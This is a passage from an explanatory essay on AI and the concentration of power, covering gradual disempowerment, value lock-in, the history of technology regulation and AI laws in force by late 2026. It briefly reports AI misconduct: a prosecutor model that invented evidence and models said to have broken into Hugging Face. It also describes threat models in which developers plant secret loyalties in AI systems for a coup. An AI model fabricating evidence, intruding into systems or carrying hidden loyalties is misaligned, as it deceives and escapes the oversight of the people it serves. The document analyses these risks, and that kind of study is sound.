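| Wages | 600 | 250 |
| Profits | 400 | 4,750 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 75 |
| Tax on profits | 120 | 1,425 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 60% | 5% |

Nobody has to be poor in the second column. The government could hand out 600, as much as people used to earn before tax, and still have 900 left, three times its old budget. But a general strike would now cost it about 5% of its revenue, down from at least 60%. The citizens also depend on a payment that the government can stop. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people live well but have little influence. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

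The example also shows why one institution may not be able to make up for another's failure. Redistribution solves the economic problem by making people depend on the state, just when the state has less reason to listen to them.

*Position* (2026) argues for taxing AI use and concludes that legislatures should pass the tax early, while they still have a reason to look after citizens. Its examples are poorly chosen, because it says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi or Omani citizens. Those citizens receive subsidies and public jobs but have little say in government, so their situation is closer to relative disempowerment.

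Norway is a counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from. But Norway still taxes wages heavily and needs its people's work, so it is only a partial test. Pensioners are another partial test. They do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But they also have relatives who work and who expect to be old one day.

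### Bad incentives, followed better

The symptom thesis applies here because markets and states already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. In one small example, the AI prosecutor trained on Old Bailey trials learned to invent evidence. If the rewards encouraged good behaviour, we would want AI to pursue them effectively.

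Trouble in one system can then spread to the others. Tobacco companies spent money for decades to influence both the law and public opinion about smoking. Similarly, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of that profit lobbying against rules that would protect them. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the shift could begin while people still have jobs. People working without AI would first lose out to teams of people and AI assistants, whose work might reflect values that the people in the team wouldn't have chosen alone.

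Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. They recommend measuring the problem, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight and building faster democratic processes, but they expect the limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. A country that adopted those limits on its own would lose wealth and influence to countries that didn't.

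The weakest part of this argument is the step from people having less influence to having none. People will own the companies that own the AI, so at least some people should keep their power. Kulveit and colleagues respond by citing England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution rich and lost power to entrepreneurs. That is a fair warning to today's shareholders, but power passed to other people, so the example doesn't show that humans as a whole could lose it. The argument can be tested over time. If AI does more and more of the work but labour's share of income stays near 60%, the theory will be in doubt.

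### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses *Gradual Disempowerment* of technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. In his reading, the paper describes only feedback loops that make matters worse, and none in which people notice the damage and push back.

People have often resisted new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better at organising because many are highly skilled. He also expects an opposing camp of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and fortunes depend on the technology, so the conflict would be between groups of people.

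Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe will happen. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Predictions about AI could have the opposite effect, alarming people so much that they prevent what was predicted. He calls such a reaction a "social singularity", meaning a break in society that comes before the expected break in technology and changes its course. He also doubts that the same thing will happen everywhere, because the European Union, China and the US have different institutions.

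Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and they answer that economic power can be used to shape both policy and opinion. The charge that they ignore resistance is therefore a little unfair. But they treat revolt mainly as something that police with AI would prevent, so the critic is right that their account is thin.

His examples also have a weakness, because the resisters were still needed. The screenwriters could win because studios had no other good source of scripts. The Luddites lost to soldiers and hangings. According to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the Swing rioters were more effective, and threshing machines didn't return on the old scale. Farmers still had to live among those labourers and hire them at harvest. The history is therefore good reason to expect a fight while people have something to withhold, but much weaker evidence about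 a fight that starts after employers and governments can do without them.

Jedlička's point about different countries is stronger. If disempowerment stopped at Europe's borders, millions of people there would remain free to object and to take in refugees. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Europe would fall behind, as a careful developer falls behind a fast one, but a large, rich bloc might hold out for decades. Jedlička admits that a failed revolt can strengthen the rulers, and that events could follow the gradual path for years before anyone rebelled. He gives reasons to think more futures are possible, but doesn't say how likely any of them is.

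For Sienicki and Sienicki, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Jedlička's history is about people regaining influence, which AI might make harder.

### How tyrannies have ended

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years, and after Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives. The economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule is short-lived by nature or has been so by luck (Econlib, 2005). He guesses there is a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand more (quoted in Econlib, 2008).

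War, resistance and failed succession have brought down most totalitarian states, according to *Stable totalitarianism*. For rulers in general, *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015. Protests and coups are connected. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue that protests threaten a leader partly because they make his allies more likely to desert him.

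| How the ruler or regime fell | Example | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by foreign enemies | Germany, 1945 | Little, unless one power dominates the world or defence becomes far easier than attack |
| Death and a change of course | China after Mao | AI could go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes, or medicine could keep him alive |
| Removal by colleagues | Nikita Khrushchev, 1964 | The ruler could replace the colleagues |
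| Protest, after which soldiers change sides | Romania, 1989 | Machines might not change sides |

In three of the four rows, the old order fell because its people died, rebelled or stopped obeying. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI could remove rulers' dependence on other people and also make it easier to seize power, even in a democracy.

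It describes three routes to a coup. A head of state could insist that AI soldiers and officials obey him personally. A developer could build AI systems with a secret loyalty, order them to pass it on to the next generation, and wait until the army had bought those later systems. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview was a mild and well-meant case of exclusive access that lasted months. Plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other troops from intervening.

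All of this depends on AI far more capable than what existed in 2025, and the first two routes also need armies or governments to hand over much of their work to it. Militaries are cautious about doing that, although a war could make them less so. On this argument, progress on alignment doesn't remove the danger and could increase it, because a plotter needs AI that reliably does what he wants.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems in different kinds of states and found that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as centralised data and gaps in oversight, don't depend on the type of regime. The systems didn't have to be advanced or accurate to help such rule. This partly supports the view that AI is a symptom, because officials can do a lot of harm with a poor tool if nobody can stop them.

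### Locking in values

The philosopher William MacAskill has done the most to popularise the idea of value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations can't change it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he defines it more broadly, so that values are locked in at a certain time if many different values could have won before it but only a much smaller set could win after it. On this definition, lock-in comes in degrees and doesn't require a tyrant.

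Most past attempts to fix the future in place failed, but he thinks this is weak evidence that the next one will fail, just as a roulette ball's wild movement is weak evidence that it will never settle. Past rulers died, and they couldn't choose their grandchildren's opinions or make sure that officials would still follow their instructions a century later. Human-level AI could change all three.

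MacAskill describes how a dominant power could preserve a constitution. The power would train an AI to understand and enforce the text, put the police and military machines under that AI's authority, and store copies of the AI in several places. It would also reload the original from time to time to check that later versions hadn't drifted from it. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about their constitution. In a darker example, Stalin makes digital copies of himself and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with them.

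If people can design the minds that come after them, doing so may be the most troubling way to fix today's values and powers in place, even though it is the gentlest. A regime would not need to spy on citizens who were designed to like it. Even kind parents might design their children to share their values. Every generation has been sure of some moral view that the next one found shocking, so a generation that could make its children agree with it would remove one of the main ways moral mistakes get corrected.

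MacAskill also argues that rulers could gain permanent control in stages, using ten years in power to secure the next twenty, and then forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The same arithmetic could let civilisation survive if its risk of catastrophe keeps falling. If a regime has a 20% chance of falling in its first term, and that chance halves with each later term, it has about a 65% chance of never falling. If the chance stayed at 20%, the regime would have about an 11% chance of lasting ten terms.

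The economist Robin Hanson is unconvinced that AI could fix today's values in place. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but it keeps breaking as the world around it changes.

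MacAskill's answer to drift is to reload the original AI. This is a good answer if someone knows that the original had the right goals, but developers can't yet establish that for any powerful model. A ruler who relied on reloading too early might lock in something he never intended, or lose control altogether.

MacAskill would like humanity to spend a long time in safety, reflecting on what is good before it does anything irreversible. This would probably take institutions strong enough to restrain competition, and Hanson also thinks such institutions are a likely source of lock-in. Caplan says much the same about world government. The policing and global governance that Bostrom considers as a defence against a black ball would carry the same risk, because a world government has no foreign enemy to defeat it.

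### Is lasting control harder than it looks?

Political scientists who study real autocracies tend to be less impressed by AI than philosophers are. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that any system for predicting dissent must either accuse many innocent people or miss real opponents. Suppose ten people in a million threaten the regime, the rest are harmless, and a program classifies 99% of each group correctly. It will catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one in a thousand people on its list is a threat. The police can pursue everyone on the list, which makes enemies of harmless people, or ignore it.

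They go too far in adding that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, because the result depends on the error rate. A second, independent check that was also 99% accurate would cut the 10,000 to about 100, and a third to about one. AI could run those checks cheaply, whereas human analysts would have a backlog.

But the checks probably wouldn't be independent, because they would all rely on data from frightened people. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. The more a regime represses people, the more they hide what they think, and the less its AI can learn about them.

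China's "health code" app shows how control can backfire. During the pandemic it gave each person a colour that could determine whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to keep them from protesting about their lost deposits. Such abuses added to the anger behind that November's protests. The government then abruptly dropped most of its restrictions, though it also detained some of the protesters. Even China's system still relies on neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations, as PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out.

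Anastasopoulos and Lian's hardest case is Iran. AI cameras failed to make women cover their hair, and they didn't keep millions of people off the streets in January 2026. The regime survived with live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Surveillance wasn't enough, so the regime depended heavily on finding men who would shoot. An army of obedient machines would have solved that problem. The political scientists have a strong argument about finding dissidents, but the fear of AI-assisted coups is mostly about who carries out the orders.

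*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) raises a difficulty that does apply to the machines. An autocrat can't threaten or torture an AI agent into compliance as he could an official. He would also have to deal with many citizens who had lost their jobs and had little reason to support him. If AI stays hard to control, it may be of little use to a dictator. That would protect people from lock-in, but only by leaving them exposed to the danger Christiano described.

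### Whose values are going in now?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI could end autocracies' need for people to carry out their orders, as Truex notes in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* *AI-Enabled Coups* implies that the leaders of AI companies are themselves among the people who most need watching.

Critics say a small group of developers is already choosing values for everyone, which is also Pope Leo's objection to a "more moral AI". Jedlička calls the lasting effects of such early choices "foundational imprints". Some Chinese models refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects, and Elon Musk has promoted his company's chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". The political scientist Jennifer Pan told Truex that she was asking the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall, and when Mao came up, DeepSeek deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket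 information. She thinks that if people come to learn about the world through a small number of models, whoever controls those models will have a lot of influence.

The people who warn about lock-in are a small group too. *Democratising Risk* argues that the dominant approach to studying existential risk doesn't represent most people's values. If researchers define a catastrophe as the loss of a valuable future, they must first decide which futures are valuable. MacAskill proposes a long period of open debate, partly to avoid deciding this too soon, but somebody would still have to organise the debate and say when it was over.

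Present AI models don't fix today's values and powers in place, because users can switch to a rival, companies replace their models within months, and a legislature can still overrule both users and companies. The situation would be much worse if each new model learned its values from the last one and nobody outside the company could inspect or change those values.

Some precautions don't require anyone to settle which values are best. Forethought recommends that developers let outsiders audit their models for secret loyalties, that armies buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. People with very different values could all support these rules, if only because each would fear what the others might do with an obedient army.

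## Can rules for one technology work while a society's values stay the same?

Thomas Midgley, an American engineer, helped create two of the most harmful products of the twentieth century. In 1921 he found that adding lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, and a few years later he helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments have since ended nearly all use of both, while people went on driving, buying refrigerators and trying to make money. These cases suggest that rules for a single technology can work without a change in a society's values. But governments have also tried to restrict nuclear weapons, biological weapons and fossil fuels, with much more mixed results.

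### Lead and CFCs

The early history of leaded petrol fits the view of capitalism's critics. Alcohol and the lead additive both prevent engine knocking, but anyone could make alcohol, whereas General Motors could patent the additive. After five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning in 1924, the companies selling the additive withdrew it for about a year, then sold it for another half-century.

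The American government began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly by accident. Its limits on exhaust fumes prompted carmakers to fit catalytic converters. Lead ruins these, so new cars needed unleaded petrol. Regulators also cut the amount of lead allowed in leaded petrol. By the 2010s the average level of lead in young American children's blood had fallen by more than 90%. Countries could act without a treaty, because a ban protected a country's own children whatever its neighbours did. Innospec, the last big manufacturer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing foreign officials, partly to keep their governments buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

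Removing lead from fuel didn't require people to stop wanting fast cars or large profits. The car industry did go on causing other harms, such as road deaths, as the symptom thesis holds. But those harms already existed when fuel contained lead and didn't grow to replace the harm from lead, so removing it was a clear gain.

CFCs were harder to deal with, because they drift through the whole atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Chemists warned of this in 1974, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs, and they later tightened this to an almost complete ban. Poorer countries had longer to comply, a fund paid for their new equipment, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

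The incentives to cut CFCs were unusually good. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting them would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer, even if the US acted alone. So the US, unlike the two AI developers in the payoff table, had reason to act without an outside penalty. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had disputed the science for years but changed its position in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes.

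Production of ozone-depleting chemicals has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040. Some producers have cheated, however. In 2018, researchers who sample the air reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell back.

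In one respect the harm did return by other means, as the symptom thesis predicts. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. But the CFCs they replaced warm the climate even more strongly, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons too, again with a rule aimed at a specific group of chemicals.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

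President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but in 2025 nine had them. The US and the Soviet Union wrote much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together while arming opposite sides in Vietnam, so it didn't depend on shared values beyond a wish to keep the bomb from spreading. Most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

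The treaty explains only part of the gap between the number of nuclear states Kennedy feared and the number today. Japan and West Germany had less need of a bomb because the United States protected them. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Still, making uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes large amounts of special equipment, which inspectors can look for.

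The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then secretly expanded its own programme. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that posed as a maker of medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Officials blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

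The Soviet Union had abolished private ownership, yet it built what was probably the largest biological weapons programme in history, so profit can't explain the programme. Domination explains it more easily, since Soviet leaders wanted military power and nobody at home could check them. Some Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating, although the US had renounced these weapons in 1969.

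A society's values don't fully explain whether it follows such rules. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, supported the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades, and joined the Montreal Protocol after winning a clause that let it finish the CFC plants in its five-year plan. Its values changed much less than its behaviour did. The better explanation is that the gains from cheating and the chances of getting caught differed from treaty to treaty.

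### Where targeted rules have struggled

Fossil fuels are the best case for the view that rules for one technology can't work while a society's values stay the same. They supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, so a limit on them affects nearly everyone, and the companies that sell them have had the money and the motive to resist one. From the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists forecast global warming quite accurately, while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% above their 1990 level.

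| | What the rules restrict | Who had to agree | Substitutes | Detecting breaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaded petrol** | One additive | Each country alone | Unleaded fuel and other additives | Easy, by testing fuel | Gone from cars by 2021 |
| **CFCs** | A small family of gases | Nearly every country, but few producers | Good ones within years | Air samples reveal emissions | Production down about 99% |
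| **Nuclear weapons** | Bombs and the material for them | Rival superpowers, then most states | Alliances, for some | Inspections, with some failures | Nine armed states in 2025 |
| **Biological weapons** | Germs and toxins for hostile use | Rival superpowers, then most states | Other weapons | Very hard, with no inspectors | A huge secret Soviet breach |
| **Fossil fuels** | The main source of energy | Every large economy | Poor at first, now often cheap | Fairly easy | Emissions still above 1990 |

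A society's values only partly explain its dependence on fossil fuels. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024. It had put a price on carbon and paid for wind farms, without giving up capitalism or asking people to go without electricity. Solar panels also became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s. Entrenched interests are much easier to defeat when voters have another source of power.

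The Biological Weapons Convention has had some value, though its record in the table looks bad. No country today openly defends having these weapons, and a government that wants them must hide the work from its scientists' colleagues abroad. Part of this restraint may come from the weapons' poor military value, since a disease can infect the army that releases it.

### Weinberg's shortcut

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory, made a general argument for preferring tractable problems. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he pointed out that social problems are hard because solving them usually means getting many people to behave differently. A "technological fix" changes the equipment so that they don't have to. It is easier to build a safer car than to make everyone drive well, and easier to supply more fresh water than to persuade people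 to use less. Weinberg hoped nuclear power would provide that water by desalinating seawater.

Weinberg knew that fixes often leave the underlying problem in place. He defended them by arguing that they give slower social change time to happen. A person with less lead in her blood, for example, can spend longer campaigning for better cities.

Some of his other examples have aged badly. He hoped the intrauterine device would make population growth easier to control, because a woman would have to decide to use it only once. Within a decade an American company was selling one, the Dalkon Shield, that caused serious infections in many women. He also suggested that the hydrogen bomb might be the nearest thing to a technological fix for war. Critics have since objected that whoever designs the fix also decides what the problem is. For example, a woman who had six children because she needed someone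 to support her in old age might have said her problem was the lack of a pension.

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who study science policy, offered a more useful criticism in *Three rules for technological fixes* (2008). They argued that fixes work well when the technology acts directly on the cause of the problem, when people can agree on whether it has worked, and when researchers can improve a technical method that already exists. Vaccination meets all three conditions, but teaching children to read doesn't, because success depends on the teacher, the child and the home, and people argue about how to measure it.

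By this standard, "making AI safe" is more like teaching children to read, because there is no agreed measure of whether a powerful model is safe. Some narrower problems may meet the standard better. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known dangerous sequences before they ship it. This may stop someone from getting a virus whichever chatbot she used, even though it doesn't stop the chatbot from giving her bad advice. But the check covers only the companies that carry it out and the sequences already recognised as dangerous.

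### Which case does AI resemble?

Training the most powerful AI models looks most like making material for nuclear weapons. It takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, nearly all made by TSMC, in buildings that are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and check what they were used for. They would have to see some commercial and military secrets, as nuclear inspectors do.

The resemblance weakens with time, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement halves six times in four years, so a model that took 64,000 chips would then take 1,000. A ton of uranium ore doesn't yield more bomb material every year in this way, and nobody can copy a bomb as they can copy a model's files.

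Controlling a small AI model that helps with biological weapons is therefore much more like enforcing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The equipment is ordinary, the same knowledge serves medicine, and an outsider can't easily tell a vaccine project from a weapons project. A rule that forbids misuse but provides no way to check compliance deserves little trust, since the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly kept a biological weapons program.

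Many everyday harms from AI are closer to those of leaded petrol. If a country requires labels on faked videos, or forbids employers to pass the costs of automation to their staff, its own people benefit even if no other country does the same. The country doesn't have to wait for a treaty, though competition may limit how far it can go.

The comparison with CFCs is less encouraging. Refrigerators worked about as well with other gases, but customers want a general AI system for its general ability. Narrower tools could replace general systems for some jobs, such as reading scans. AI also has no equivalent of the ozone hole, which could be tracked with a single measurement that anyone could repeat and that clearly got worse.

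Politically, AI increasingly resembles fossil fuels. The companies that sell it are very rich, and every hospital or ministry that comes to rely on their products becomes another ally against restrictions. The main difference is that governments tried to limit coal after two centuries of dependence on it, while most of the economy could still manage without advanced AI. If dependence is what makes rules fail, that is a reason to write rules for AI early.

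### The rules in force and the rules in draft

By early December 2026 a handful of laws applied to the developers of the most capable models, and several more were on the way.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models** | Anyone who offers such a model in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data. For the most powerful, also risk assessment, incident reports and security | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
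| **California's SB 53** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | A public safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Large developers of such models | A public safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
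| **FRONTIER Act (US House)** | Developers of the most advanced models, in tiers by size | Risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports | A bill since July 2026 |
| **China's planned legislation** | Not yet settled | Safety standards for the whole life of an AI system | Planned, with no date |

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to fix or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A company with a turnover of $400 billion could be fined up to $12 billion.

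The office has started to use these powers, but gently. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent model developers its first formal requests on 24 August. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The EU has also postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

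The American state laws mostly require companies to tell the public and the government what they are doing. That is useful, but a company can publish a weak safety framework and follow it faithfully. SB 53's coverage also depends on a fixed threshold of computing power. If the computing power needed to match a given model keeps halving at the same rate, four years from now a developer could match a model trained at that threshold with about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. That is below both the Californian threshold and the EU's threshold of 10^25 for its extra duties. Legislators would need to keep updating the number or measure what models can do. The EU can also apply its extra duties to individual models below its threshold.

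Eleven AI bills had cleared committee in Congress by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The most important bill for developers is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced with cosponsors from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill is meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state regulation. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

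Democrats take over both chambers of Congress that month and are planning many more AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the midterm elections gave her party a mandate to regulate AI and that it can't wait until 2028. But President Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as a chance for lighter regulation.

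Trump has preferred a voluntary arrangement. In September six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

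China already requires companies that offer chatbots to the public to pass security reviews, and it requires labels on AI-generated material. In November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The security reviews also check that chatbots don't undermine the state, so rules for one technology can serve the governing party as well as the public.

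### Who writes the rules?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. A structural critic would expect this to happen with AI because, if the problem is that a few companies have too much power, they will use some of that power to influence the law.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company had long presented itself as the one that wanted tough rules. The draft would let the government block a model, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

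1. The model must pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
2. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.
3. The Commerce Department must ask a federal court for an order and prove its case there. No other agency may suspend a model.

Independent evaluators would check the models. They would need no licence, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks likewise chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many poor-quality ones.

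Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which would set standards for evaluators. Both would override state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE. Anthropic's draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it would give the Commerce Department no power to set stricter standards later, so only Congress could tighten the rules. A court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape, and AI that does AI research, but concludes that business interests prevailed over safety.

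*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints replies from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas written as a bill, and that the draft didn't contain everything the company hoped to see in law. He said the company would revise the wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough". He defended the role of the courts by saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and a government could abuse it, and he said the damage thresholds came from California law. He compared the override of state laws to the Atomic Energy Act, and emergency blocking to the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces or from chemicals.

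The nuclear comparison weakens the case for the draft. An American reactor needs a federal licence to operate, and the regulator can order it to shut down without going to court first. States gave up much of their say over nuclear safety, but they got a strong federal regulator in return. Mowshowitz objects to the chemical comparison because mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so he thinks the government should be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court.

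Cimino's worry about abuse is still serious. An official who could switch off any model on his own authority could also threaten a company that had annoyed the president. Having a court review an emergency order within days and weigh the danger on both sides would address much of Cimino's concern without requiring the government to win in court before it acts.

The episode partly confirms the structural critic's prediction. A company with access to lawmakers offered them a draft that protected the company from the government in ways they might not have noticed. But capture is much harder when outsiders can read the draft. After this one leaked, advocates compared it with a stronger existing bill, and the company promised changes within days.

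In late November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed tougher principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including evaluators who work inside the companies and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also described steps the company had taken voluntarily. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), an article in a conservative magazine, notes that his proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic, so suspicion of companies that propose their own rules isn't confined to the left. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed with him that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race.

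A company's support for a rule is weak evidence about whether the rule is good. DuPont had something to gain from the end of CFCs, but the world was right to end them. It helped that governments set the limits and that scientists who didn't work for DuPont measured the results. Legislators can ask whether an AI bill gives these jobs to people independent of the company, who oversees those people, and whether anyone can tighten the rules without the company's consent.

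If industry capture made targeted AI rules hopeless, it would make structural reform hopeless too. A plan to break up large companies, tax their profits or replace growth as a national goal has to get through the same legislatures and face the same lobbyists, and probably more of them, because it threatens more industries.

### Rules that target power

Structural critics have options between AI safety rules, which target technical capabilities, and a new civilisation. They can support laws that target particular kinds of power over people. Competition law can stop one company from controlling the chips, the data centres and the models. Labour law can decide who pays when software replaces a worker, as the Chinese courts have done, and data law can decide what a company may collect and train on. In September the US House passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data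 centres the full cost of the new power they need, according to an Associated Press report on the news site Broadband Breakfast. The bill directly targets extraction, but it is modest because regulators could consider the idea and reject it.

Such laws are often weaker in practice than on paper. The EU fined Google $1 billion in July for breaking its competition rules, according to a video caption in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). A fine of that size, roughly one day's revenue for Google's parent company, doesn't change ownership.

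Competition law can also conflict with safety. Breaking up a leading developer would give each new company less power over others, but it might also leave more companies racing to develop AI. If the leading developers agreed to slow down, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel, even if its purpose was to prevent a disaster. Legislators could permit agreements about testing and the pace of development while still forbidding agreements about prices, provided that someone other than the companies decides which agreements are allowed.

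## Where should effort go first?

People who want safer AI, weaker monopolies and better values have limited time and money, so they must choose where to start. Those who try to choose carefully tend to use one of two methods. Donella Meadows, an American environmental scientist, ranked the places to intervene in a system and put the system's goals and underlying outlook near the top. Effective altruists ask how much good one more person's work would do, which usually favours narrower problems.

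### Twelve places to intervene

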